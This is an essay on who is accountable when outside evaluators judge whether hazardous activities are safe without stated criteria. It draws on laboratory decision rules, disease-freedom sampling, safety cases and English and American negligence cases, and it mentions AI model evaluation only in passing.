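# Accountability when a safety judgement is passed to an outside evaluator without published criteria

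## What is handed over when an outsider judges safety

Many organisations ask an outsider whether a hazardous activity is safe enough to go ahead. Health authorities consult expert panels. Companies hire investigators after a computer break-in before they reconnect their systems, and developers of advanced AI ask outside groups to test their models or to read the written case for releasing them. The outsider often knows more about the danger than the organisation does, and usually has less to gain from a favourable answer. But the arrangement works poorly when nobody has stated in advance what "safe enough" means. The outsider gives an opinion, and the organisation relies on it to go ahead. If harm follows, it can be hard to find anyone who decided that the danger was acceptable.

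The *risk owner* is the person or organisation that runs the activity and has the power to stop it. Safeguards rarely remove a danger completely, and *residual risk* is what remains. Somebody has to make the *sufficiency judgement*, the decision that the evidence or the safeguards are good enough to proceed. An *outside evaluator* is a body separate from the risk owner that tests, reviews, advises on or approves the activity. A *criterion* is a statement, made before the judgement, of what evidence is required and what result is acceptable. *Sign-off* is a statement, by someone entitled to make it, that the activity may proceed. *Deferral* happens when people treat the evaluator's conclusion as settling the sufficiency judgement, whether or not the evaluator meant it as sign-off.

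### Three questions in one

"Is it safe?" contains three separate questions: what the risk is, how much risk is acceptable, and whether to proceed.

In 1983, an American committee studying how federal agencies regulate substances that may cause cancer separated describing a risk from deciding what to do about it. In the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the committee used the term "risk assessment" only for describing the harm: what a substance does to people, how the effect changes with the dose, how many people come into contact with it, and how uncertain all of this is. It called choosing a response "risk management". The committee put the acceptability of a risk under management because it saw acceptability as a value judgement, like whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

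Later frameworks give acceptability a stage of its own. The framework from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC, 2017), a non-profit body that advises policy makers, has an evaluation step between understanding a risk and deciding what to do about it. At that step, according to IRGC's short summary, people compare the findings with "specific criteria determined by decision-makers". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar order for the most capable AI systems. The developer sets criteria at the planning stage, analyses the risk, compares the results with the criteria, and considers release only if the risk is acceptable. Even then, it may have reasons to delay release or restrict access, so judging the risk acceptable does not settle whether to proceed.

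The three questions also call for different people. A toxicologist can estimate how many extra tumours a dose will cause, but has no special authority on how many are tolerable. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

In practice, measuring a risk overlaps with judging whether it is acceptable, because measurement involves choices. The 1983 committee gave the example of extrapolating from high doses to low ones. Laboratories give animals large doses, while regulators want to know about much smaller ones, where the risk may be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The largest animal study at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumours by 1 percent. The committee plotted five mathematical curves for a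 single mouse experiment. All five may fit the data equally well, but they give different risks at low doses. Biological evidence makes some of the curves less plausible (the committee thought most experts would discard one of them), but somebody still has to choose among the rest, and a cautious person will choose a curve that gives a higher risk. An evaluator who supplies a single number without the full range of estimates has therefore already made part of the acceptability judgement, unless the client fixed the method beforehand.

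IRGC recommends that different people be responsible for appraising a risk and for managing it, so that each activity stays objective and accountable, but that both groups take part in the evaluation step.

### The house inspection

Home buyers in the United States sometimes treat the three questions as one. Before the sale, the buyer often pays an inspector to look over the house. In LookSmart Home Inspections' *Can a House Pass a Home Inspection?*, an inspector writes that buyers sometimes ask him near the end, "Did the house pass?" He tells them that there is no passing grade, and that whether the house is good enough to buy is their decision. MassHousing, the housing finance agency of Massachusetts, gives buyers the same answer and contrasts the home inspection with a municipal one, which a house can fail because the inspector checks it against local codes.

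*The Standard of Practice for Home Inspections* (2026), from the American Society of Home Inspectors, requires inspectors to report any component that, in their professional judgement, is unsafe or significantly deficient. But they do not have to give an opinion on whether the structure is adequate, or calculate how much weight a deck can bear. The society approved this version in January 2026, but it has not yet taken effect.

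Suppose a buyer reads a report with no warning about the deck, buys the house and invites forty people to a party on it. The inspector assessed the deck's visible condition, but the buyer took the report to mean that the deck was strong enough and that the purchase and the party could go ahead. If the deck collapses, the buyer will point to the clean report and the inspector to the rule about load capacity. Both will be telling the truth, but nobody decided that the deck could hold forty people.

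### Four roles for an outside body

The inspector's job was to measure, which is one of four roles that an outside body can have.

- Measuring. The evaluator tests or inspects something and reports the findings. It answers the question of what the risk is, within the scope and access that the client allowed.
- Reviewing the risk owner's argument. Here the risk owner writes the case for safety and the outsider looks for mistakes in it. The 1983 committee wanted American agencies to work this way: as the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) recounts, it recommended that agencies publish their written risk assessments before making a decision and have scientists from outside the agency review them. A reviewer who finds no serious mistake has accepted the reasoning, which is different from accepting the level of risk.
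- Advising on the decision. The outsider recommends going ahead, waiting or adding safeguards, and so has to take a view on all three questions. The risk owner remains free to ignore the advice.
- Making the decision. A regulator with the power to refuse a licence is in this position. The risk owner cannot proceed without its approval, though it can still choose to stop.

What counts as a mistake depends on the evaluator's role. A body that measures can get a measurement wrong, and a reviewer can overlook a flaw, but neither decides whether to proceed, so neither can get that decision wrong. The contract or mandate normally makes the role clear, but public statements often do not, since a phrase like "independently assessed" fits all four roles.

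Deferral can also change an adviser's role without anyone rewriting its mandate. If a risk owner always does what its adviser recommends, the adviser is making the decisions in practice, though it may still have an adviser's budget, access and legal duties.

### Three ways for a criterion to be missing

Whatever the evaluator's role, people can learn from its findings whether the risk is acceptable only if it has something to compare them with. This basis for comparison can be missing in three ways.

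Ziosi and colleagues find that there is commonly no criterion for the overall risk of an AI model. Developers set limits for particular dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, but the rules for combining them into one verdict are often missing or implicit. It is unclear, for instance, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. An evaluator who has to judge the model as a whole must invent a rule or leave the question open.

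In other cases a criterion exists but is secret, sometimes with good reason. A customs service that published exactly what triggers a search, for example, would help smugglers avoid one. People inside the organisation can still check a decision against a secret criterion, but outsiders cannot do so or tell whether somebody moved the limit after seeing the result. A dated record that a court or an inquiry can open later partly solves this problem.

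In the remaining case, an organisation publishes the factors it will consider but gives no weights or threshold, and the list is easy to mistake for a real criterion. The 1983 committee described risk management as a process that considers political, social, economic and engineering information along with information about the risk. This was a reasonable description, and the committee did not offer it as a test. If an agency adopted the same list as its published policy, it could show that it had considered every item and still reach either answer. Ziosi and colleagues mention a better method, multi-criteria decision analysis, in which the people deciding give each factor a weight before they compare the options, but they add that such techniques remain largely untested for advanced AI.

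### Accountability, liability and blame

"Accountability" is used loosely in politics. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, tried to give it a narrow meaning that researchers could check against real arrangements. He defines it as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, professional body or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a forced resignation, a veto or bad publicity. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely supplying information.

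A company that posts a safety report on its website is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when a specific body can question it about the report and act on the answers. Bovens allows this obligation to be voluntary, as when an organisation submits to an audit that no law requires. An outside evaluator can therefore be a forum, meaning a body to which the risk owner answers. The evaluator also has its own conduct to explain, and often only the client that pays it is in a position to ask for that explanation.

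Bovens's list of seven elements does not include a standard of conduct, but a forum can hardly judge without one. He writes that different forums apply different criteria of responsible conduct, and he considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts have detailed legal standards. The introductory chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a 2015 passage in which the political scientist Johan Olsen explicitly includes "formulating and applying normative standards" in what accountability involves. Together, the two accounts make accountability the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it against a standard and impose consequences.

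Liability is narrower than accountability. It is legal responsibility for harm, usually to pay compensation. A minister who has to defend a policy in parliament is accountable for it but may owe nobody any money. Blame is a judgement that a person acted wrongly. Accountability can end in blame, but Bovens notes that forums often judge actors favourably and even reward them.

### The problem of many hands

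The discussion so far has involved one actor answering to the forum, but in large organisations there are usually many. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He called this "the problem of many hands".

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, considers two common ways around the problem and finds neither sufficient. One is to hold the person at the top responsible, but Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer little for it, and the search for anyone else often stops there. The other is to hold only the organisation responsible, which makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, regardless of what each of them did.

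Thompson prefers to ask whether a particular person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted without compulsion or ignorance. The question gets easier to answer as the outcome is described more specifically. It may be possible to name someone who skipped the usual precautions in drilling an oil well, even if it is impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage from the spill. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance, because some kinds of failure are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them, even without knowing who will fail or when. He concedes that the method does not always work, because the harm can be greater than the individual faults combined.

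Using an outside evaluator involves more people in the safety judgement, some of them in a different organisation. In one of the strategies that Bovens describes, a forum starts with the most senior person and lets each superior deal with his or her own subordinates. That strategy does not work across the two organisations, because no chain of command connects the risk owner's chief executive to the evaluator's staff. Ignorance also becomes a more plausible excuse on both sides. The risk owner can say that it asked because it lacked the expertise, and the evaluator can say that it did not know how the client would use its findings. Thompson's point about predictable failures weakens both excuses. If clients regularly present test results as proof of safety, an experienced evaluator should expect the next client to do the same.

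### The accountability gap

The accountability gap opens when three conditions hold at once. The risk owner defers to the evaluator and answers questions about its decision by citing the evaluator's conclusion. The evaluator says its remit did not include deciding how much risk was acceptable. The forum that holds them to account has no standard by which to judge either.

In Bovens's terms, much of the accountability relationship remains when an outside evaluator judges safety without published criteria. A parliamentary committee could summon both parties, question them for a day and get complete and honest answers. But it would still have trouble reaching a judgement, and so would have little basis for imposing consequences.

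Changing any one of the conditions helps. If the risk owner has to give its own reasons for proceeding, the forum can examine them. If the evaluator's remit includes the decision, the evaluator has to defend it. A published criterion helps by distinguishing between the possible faults. If the measured risk was above the stated limit and the activity went ahead anyway, whoever let it proceed is at fault. If the reported figure was below the limit but the measurement was careless, the evaluator is at fault.

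Forums often judge people without a prior criterion. Courts ask whether someone took reasonable care, and parliaments force out ministers who broke no written rule. Olsen's wording allows for this too, since he speaks of formulating standards as well as applying them. But a forum that formulates its standard afterwards usually does so because something went wrong, so it already knows the outcome. It may see a reasonable gamble as reckless because it ended in disaster, and it may never examine reckless gambles that ended well. Hindsight is also no use for rare and very severe harms, because the activity can run for years on a poor sufficiency judgement before anything happens that would prompt a forum to examine it.

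## What a stated criterion does

Two people who apply different criteria can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an activity is safe enough. Testing laboratories routinely face this problem, and the organisations that write their guidance have worked out the calculations it requires.

### One measurement, several verdicts

Suppose a factory may discharge water containing at most 100 units of a pollutant per litre. A laboratory tests a sample and reports 95 units per litre with a standard uncertainty of 5, which indicates how far the true value is likely to be from 95. Does the water comply?

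The water passes under the simplest rule, which accepts any measured value within the limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls this rule "simple acceptance". The guide also gives a formula for the probability that the item really complies. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nobody knew much about the water beforehand, the probability is Φ((T − y)/u), where T is the limit, y the measured value, u the standard uncertainty and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Here T is 100, y is 95 and u is 5, so the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. The laboratory therefore passes the water despite a chance of about 16 percent that it breaks the limit. With a measured value of exactly 100, that chance would be 50 percent.

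A more cautious client may want that chance to be at most 5 percent. The laboratory then needs a *guard band*, a margin between the limit and the highest measured value it will pass. For 5 percent, the margin is 1.64 standard uncertainties, or 8.2 units, so the highest passing value is about 91.8 and the water fails.

Both clients have the same limit and the same laboratory result. They differ only in the *decision rule*, the part of a criterion that sets how to treat uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes a rule with four verdicts, in which results near the limit get a "conditional pass" or a "conditional fail". A rule can also put the margin on the far side of the limit, so that an item fails only when it has clearly broken the limit,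 as police do with speeding drivers. In OIML's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. Police who want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or above.

| Decision rule (limit 100, standard uncertainty 5) | Highest value that passes | Verdict on 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 100 | Pass |
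| Guard band of 1.64 standard uncertainties | 91.8 | Fail |
| Guard band of 2 standard uncertainties | 90 | Fail |
| Four verdicts, with guard bands of 2 standard uncertainties | 90 | Conditional pass |
| Guard band of 1.64 standard uncertainties beyond the limit | 108.2 | Pass |

Even the default in a single standard can change. In 2012, OIML gave the default guard band in ISO 14253-1, which covers the inspection of manufactured parts, as 2 standard uncertainties. For the 2017 edition, ILAC lists about 1.66 standard uncertainties. With the factory's numbers, a measurement of 91 would fail under the older default and pass under the newer one.

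Cautious inspection also rejects good products, and OIML calculates how many for a maker of electrical resistors. Of every 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification and 10 do not. With a small guard band, the inspection rejects 9 of the 10 bad resistors but also 7 good ones, so 44 percent of the resistors the maker throws away were fine. For a given instrument, a wider guard band lets fewer bad resistors through but wastes more good ones. A better instrument would reduce both errors but cost more.

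### What laboratories have to agree beforehand

ISO/IEC 17025:2017 is the international standard used to accredit laboratories, according to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. It does not prescribe a single decision rule, but it requires a laboratory to state the rule it uses. ILAC's summary lists what the laboratory must do when a customer wants a verdict such as "pass" or "fail". The laboratory must clearly define the specification and the decision rule. Unless the specification already contains the rule, the laboratory must tell the customer which rule it has selected and get the customer's agreement. It must document the rule, taking into account the risk of passing a bad item or failing a good one. Its report must identify which results the verdict covers, which requirements the item met or failed, and which rule the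 laboratory applied.

ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, because a result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. ILAC also concludes that the customer takes the risk of a wrong verdict, since the customer specifies the rule. If the factory agreed to simple acceptance and its water later turns out to break the limit, it cannot say that the laboratory decided a 16 percent chance was acceptable. The laboratory is still responsible for the quality of its measurement.

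A customer who does not need a verdict can ask for only the measured value and its uncertainty, which puts the laboratory in the same position as the home inspector. A customer may also agree to a rule without understanding it, and ILAC concedes that some laboratories and customers may have to learn more about the statistics. But even a customer who signs without reading the rule leaves a record of who chose it, and an inquiry can start from that record.

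### When a search finds nothing

Many safety judgements rest on a search that found nothing, such as tests of cattle herds for a disease, a drug trial in which nobody was harmed, or swabs from a building after an anthrax attack. To be certain that a population is free of an infection, investigators would have to use a perfect test on every individual. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* concludes that such proof is out of reach. Investigators can still work out how strong a conclusion a clean sample supports.

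Suppose that a fraction p of a country's herds is infected, and that vets test n herds, chosen at random, with a perfect test. Each herd has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean sample would take a lot of luck. By convention, people often rule out any value of p that would give a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

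p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the upper 95 percent bound on the infection rate. There is also a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 60 trouble-free operations has shown, at this level of confidence, only that the complication rate is below about 5 percent.

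The table shows how many clean samples are needed to support each of four claims, first with a perfect test and then with one that detects only half of the true positives.

| Claim | Clean samples needed, perfect test | Clean samples needed, test that misses half |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1%, with 95% confidence | 299 | 598 |
| Below 1%, with 99% confidence | 459 | 919 |
| Below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | 2,995 | 5,990 |
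| Below 0.1%, with 99% confidence | 4,603 | 9,209 |

If an evaluator reports 500 clean samples from a perfect test, the bound is about 0.6 percent. That meets a client's requirement of less than 1 percent, but not one of less than 0.1 percent. A client who never stated a figure learns only that the evaluator found no problems, and may well assume that none exist.

The last column adjusts the formula for a test that detects only a fraction s of the true positives. Each sample then comes back positive with probability ps instead of p, and the bound becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s. If s is one half, 299 clean samples support only "below 2%" instead of "below 1%".

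The European Food Safety Authority's *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* states such a criterion in full. Lumpy skin disease is a viral infection of cattle. To show that a country is free of it, the report proposes testing enough herds to detect an infection rate of 3.5 percent of herds with 95 percent confidence, using a blood test that detects 80 percent of infections. The formula then gives 106 herds, the figure in the report. The 80 percent was a judgement. Experiments had put the test's sensitivity at 83 percent, a preliminary field study in Bulgaria found only 59 percent, and later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75 to 80 percent. If the Bulgarian figure were right, the country would need to test 144 herds, and 106 negative herds would support only a claim that fewer than 4.7 percent of herds were infected. Because the authority published its assumption, a critic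 can do this calculation and argue about the result.

Often nobody knows a test's sensitivity well. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2025) treats sensitivity as uncertain, with a range of plausible values that depends on how much earlier testing there has been. Green expects this uncertainty to increase the required sample in most cases. If nobody has any idea of the sensitivity, no number of clean results supports a bound, because the test may be unable to detect the problem at all. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a claim that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

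The calculation also depends on random sampling. Vets who visit only the herds near a main road have learned about herds near main roads.

The bound is easy to misuse even when the sampling is good. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* points out that all-negative results support the conclusion that the infection rate is below the chosen threshold, but one positive result does not show that the rate is above it. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. Suppose a new treatment has harmed none of 100 patients and an old one has harmed 200 of 10,000. The bound for the new treatment is 3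 percent and the rate for the old one is 2 percent, so a doctor who compares the two figures will choose the old treatment, although the new one may be much safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection from a Bayesian position, arguing that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to a worse decision later, and that it is better to use all the available information and report the full range of uncertainty. That is good advice for a client who will do the later calculation, but one who only wants a "yes" or "no" still needs somebody to set a limit.

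### Whose values are in the numbers

The figure of 299 samples follows mathematically from 1 percent and 95 percent, but somebody has to choose those two percentages. OIML calls the choice of limits "business or policy decisions" and leaves it outside the guide. Green likewise leaves the tolerated error rates to the user, since they depend on how much harm a false alarm and a missed infection would each do. A false alarm harms the farmer whose healthy herd is put under restrictions, while a missed infection harms the neighbours of the infected herd. The farmer and the neighbours may well want different error rates without either making a statistical mistake.

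The classic treatment, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that later became the book *Acceptable Risk*, argues that people accept options, each with its own benefits, costs and risks, rather than a level of risk by itself. A side effect in one patient in a thousand may be tolerable in a vaccine against a deadly disease but not in one against the common cold. There is therefore no all-purpose number for acceptable risk, and no value-free method for deciding what risk is acceptable. The report examines professional judgement, comparison with risks that society has tolerated before, and formal techniques such as cost-benefit analysis. Each brings in assumptions about what matters, which people notice less when the method looks objective.

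If nobody states the limit or the tolerated error, someone usually settles them anyway, without meaning to. Suppose a manager approves a budget for 100 samples, all of them come back clean, and the organisation reopens a site. Even with a perfect test, 100 clean samples show only that the contamination rate is likely to be below 3 percent. The organisation has acted as if 3 percent were good enough, but the closest anyone came to deciding that was when the manager approved the laboratory budget. In another organisation, the choice might be made by an analyst who uses 95 percent confidence because it is the software's default, or by an official who reads "none detected" as "none".

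### The case against fixing the criterion

Many experienced evaluators would refuse to commit to a number in advance, and they have good reasons.

OIML's method covers an item with one measurable property, an agreed limit and a known uncertainty. A new pathogen or a new kind of machine may have none of these. A panel that has to set a threshold before it understands the hazard will probably choose something it can measure, and may miss what causes the harm. A rule also covers only what its writers foresaw. If the decisive evidence takes another form, an evaluator bound by the rule has to ignore the evidence or break the rule.

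Some expertise is also hard to write down. An engineer who has inspected two hundred bridges may rightly distrust one because of the noise it makes under a lorry, yet be unable to say what kind of noise should close a bridge. If the criterion counts only cracks of a certain length, the inspection loses the most useful part of the engineer's expertise.

Stated criteria can also be gamed. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions while it was running. The limit and the test procedure were both public, and the company designed for them. A risk owner can also exploit a published decision rule without changing the product. For example, with the guard band of 8.2 units, an item whose true value is exactly at the limit of 100 has a 5 percent chance of passing on any one measurement. If the owner can measure it 14 times, with independent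 errors, and submit only the best result, the chance of a pass rises above 50 percent.

A threshold can also be set too early. People build contracts, equipment and year-on-year comparisons around the number, which makes it hard to change even if it was based on a guess. Companies already below it have little reason to improve further. Fischhoff and colleagues' argument that acceptability depends on the alternatives also supports the sceptics, because a limit that made sense when a dangerous product had no substitute may be far too lax once a safer one is on the market. And a risk owner can avoid responsibility by citing a number as easily as by citing an expert, saying that the result was within the limit and that nobody asked for more.

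Two of these objections are in tension, though. The engineer's ear is valuable because there were two hundred earlier bridges, and later inspections showed which suspicions were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice with a hazard that has never occurred. So the newness of a hazard weakens the case for a fixed threshold, but it also weakens the case for trusting an expert's unexplained judgement.

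### Stating a criterion without a number

The objections are strong against a fixed numerical threshold but much weaker against saying anything at all beforehand. Criminal courts in England and America do not tell jurors what percentage of certainty they need, but everyone knows before the trial what the offence consists of, that the prosecution has to prove it, and that the proof must be very strong. An outside evaluator can similarly publish beforehand the questions it will ask and who has to prove what, and give its reasons afterwards.

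Assigning the burden of proof has much of the effect of a guard band. In the factory example, the water is at 95 with an uncertainty of 5. If the regulator has to show that the water breaks the limit, the factory may carry on, but if the factory has to show that the water complies, a 16 percent chance of a breach is a serious problem for it. Even without a written figure such as 1.64, the result depends on who has the burden of proof, which a bare list of factors leaves unspecified.

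This arrangement can address most of the sceptics' worries. An evaluator can publish its questions without publishing its test items, just as examination boards publish the syllabus and keep the paper secret. It can require the risk owner to disclose every attempt, including the failures. It can change its questions as it learns about the hazard, as long as it dates each change and makes it before seeing the next result. The bridge engineer can record what the noise was like and why it was worrying, instead of writing a rule about noises. Another engineer can then go and listen.

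Even with the same questions and the same burden of proof, two competent panels can reach opposite conclusions, each with respectable reasons. The reasons a panel writes after a decision may also leave out what actually influenced it, such as a deadline. Where a hazard is familiar and measurable, as with pollutants in water, a numerical limit with a decision rule is better because outsiders can check the verdict. Where a hazard is unfamiliar, questions, a burden of proof and reasons may be the most anyone can honestly offer, and a court or a parliament can still test them.

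### Safety cases

A *safety case* sets out such reasons as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. British regulators have long relied on safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and some AI developers' risk reports have a similar structure.

A safety case has three parts. The *claims* are statements that can be true or false, with a main claim at the top and narrower ones beneath it. The *evidence* consists of test results, inspections, calculations and operating records. The *arguments* explain why the evidence supports the narrower claims, and why these together support the main one.

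In the cattle survey, for example, the main claim is that fewer than 3.5 percent of the country's herds have lumpy skin disease. The supporting claims are that the vets chose herds at random, that the blood test detects at least 80 percent of infections, and that all 106 herds tested negative. The evidence is the list of selected herds, the trials of the blood test and the laboratory's results. The argument is the calculation that leads from these to 3.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the reasons for preferring the Serbian and North Macedonian trials to the Bulgarian one.

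A reviewer can now dispute a specific claim. If the Bulgarian study is the better guide, the claim about the blood test fails, and so does the main claim, even though nobody has found an infected animal. The reviewer can also look for missing claims, such as that no farmer refused the test. This is harder than checking the stated claims, but it matters more because the risk owner usually writes the case and has good reason to present favourable evidence. Whether 3.5 percent is low enough is a separate question, which the survey's designers answered when they put that figure in the main claim.

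## Who answers in law when the judgement is wrong

People harmed by an activity usually sue the company that ran it. They turn to the evaluator when that company is bankrupt or the law limits what it has to pay. If a public authority allowed the activity, a court may also review how the authority decided. Judges apply different rules to each of these parties, so a missing criterion does not affect them all equally.

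### The risk owner

In nuclear safety, Principle 1 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), issued with eight other organisations, places the "prime responsibility for safety" on whoever is responsible for the facility or activity. A licensed operator keeps this responsibility for the facility's whole lifetime and cannot delegate it, though designers, manufacturers and contractors have responsibilities of their own. The regulator must be satisfied with the safety measures before a plant can start up, but the prime responsibility stays with the operator. An operator that never applied for a licence also has this responsibility.

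The principles bind the IAEA's own operations and those it assists. Countries can otherwise choose whether to adopt them. The principles do not define what an operator owes to people it harms, which depends on national law.

In English law, a company that hires a competent independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. If a bakery sensibly chooses a haulage firm and the lorry driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist has to sue the haulage firm. A *non-delegable duty* is an exception. Someone with such a duty can pay another person to do the work, but is still liable if that person does it carelessly. The House of Lords' *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995) gives an example from 1961, the *Riverstone Meat* case. A fitter working for a ship repairer failed to secure a valve cover, and the cargo was damaged on the voyage. The cargo's owner recovered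 the loss from the shipowner, even though the repairer had a good reputation.

English courts do not apply this exception to every dangerous activity. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the school's duty was non-delegable. It looked for a claimant who was vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, an existing relationship between them, and a contractor doing part of the job the defendant had taken on. A school pupil or a hospital patient fits this description easily. Someone who lives near a chemical works may not, because the works never took that person into its care.

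Even without a non-delegable duty, a risk owner must itself act carefully. A court can ask whether a careful company would have gone ahead with the information it had, including the evaluator's opinion. The company's best argument is usually that it relied on an expert, and the strength of that argument depends partly on whether the company could have noticed that the expert was wrong.

### A ship and an aircraft

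The bulk carrier *Nicholas H* was sailing from South America to Italy in February 1986 when a crack appeared in its hull. The ship anchored off Puerto Rico, where more cracks developed. At the US Coast Guard's urging, its owners called in a surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a Japanese classification society. Classification societies are private bodies that inspect ships against their own rules. Shipowners can hardly operate without their approval, because an unapproved ship is too expensive to insure and no sensible customer will hire it.

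The surveyor recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and putting the ship in dry dock. The owners objected. On 2 March the surveyor accepted temporary repairs instead, and the ship sailed the same day. The new welding cracked on 3 March, and on 9 March the ship sank.

The cargo was worth more than $6 million. The law capped the shipowners' liability according to the ship's tonnage, so the cargo owners settled with them for about $500,000 and sued NKK for the rest. To decide the point of law, the courts assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that his carelessness had caused the loss. The only question left was whether NKK owed the cargo owners a duty of care, and the House of Lords decided by four votes to one that it did not.

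Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech for the majority, was willing to assume that the surveyor and the cargo owners were closely enough connected for a duty to exist. But English law also requires a duty to be "fair, just and reasonable", and he thought this one was not. Internationally agreed rules divided losses between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides insured themselves accordingly. If NKK had to pay, it would probably pass the cost on to shipowners, who would then lose the protection of the cap on their liability. NKK was also a non-profit body working for safety at sea, and carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. Lord Steyn feared that the threat of lawsuits would make such societies defensive, and perhaps unwilling to survey the ships that most needed it.

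Lord Lloyd dissented. The surveyor's first recommendation had in practice kept the ship in port, and once he withdrew it the ship was almost certain to sail. Lord Lloyd called the prediction about insurance costs guesswork because nobody had produced evidence for it. He thought ordinary negligence law covered careless advice that led to the physical loss of property.

NKK's own rules required repairs to be made "to the satisfaction of the Surveyor". This criterion identifies who decides but not what standard the repairs must meet. The surveyor could therefore go from requiring dry dock to accepting temporary welding within a few days without breaching any written limit.

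Three years later, the English Court of Appeal decided a similar question about an aircraft in *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports. A man had built the aircraft from a kit. An inspector certified it as airworthy, and the Popular Flying Association issued the certificate of fitness for flight. The propeller did not match the gearbox, and the aircraft crashed, injuring a passenger. The court held that the inspector and the association both owed the passenger a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse refused to apply the reasoning from the *Nicholas H* to personal injuries. The ruling settled only that a duty existed, so the passenger still had to prove that the inspection was careless.

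*The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities*, a journal note on the case, treats the kind of harm as the crucial factor, because the law protects health more than wealth. It adds that the aircraft could not legally have taken off without the certificate. But NKK had nearly as much practical power over the *Nicholas H*, so the difference in power cannot explain much of the difference in outcome.

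### What the evaluator undertook to do

Personal injury alone does not make an evaluator liable. The British Geological Survey tested wells in Bangladesh, but not for arsenic, and a man who said that arsenic in his drinking water had poisoned him sued its parent body. He argued that the survey's report had led the health authorities to believe the water was safe. According to the summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, between 35 and 77 million people were at risk from contaminated water. The House of Lords still found the claim hopeless in 2006. Nobody had asked the geologists whether the water was fit to drink, and their report listed the elements they had tested for, which did not include arsenic.

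A commentator in the ODG archive, which collects lawyers' online discussions, compares the geologists to someone who writes a careless textbook. A digest of *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* quotes the point that the report was not presented as a certificate that the water was drinkable, and that the orthodox view at the time was that arsenic testing was unnecessary. The judges also thought that, even if the geologists had owed a duty, it would have been hard to show that following that view was negligent.

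Many American courts approach the matter through section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law that states can adopt. The section covers someone who undertakes a service for one party and should recognise that it is necessary for protecting another. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* sets out the elements as California courts apply them. The provider must have failed to take reasonable care, and the failure must have caused physical harm. In addition, at least one of the following has to be true:

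- the provider's carelessness increased the risk;
- the provider had taken on a duty that the client owed to the injured person;
- the harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the service.

Suppose a landlord pays an engineer to inspect a balcony, the engineer misses a crack, and the balcony later collapses under a tenant. The engineer can argue that the inspection did not increase the risk, because the crack was already there, and that the landlord never transferred to him the duty to keep the building safe. But if the landlord cancelled her own checks because of the inspection, the tenant can cite that reliance against the engineer. Georgia's courts had disagreed about whether a client's reliance was enough before the state's supreme court adopted section 324A in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), a case about an employer's insurer.

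Deferring to an evaluator can therefore make it more likely to be held liable under American law, because the more completely the client relied on the evaluator, the easier it is for a victim to meet the last condition. The evaluator is then likely to argue, as the home inspector did about the strength of the balcony, that the judgement was outside the scope of its work.

### Why a missing criterion makes negligence harder to prove

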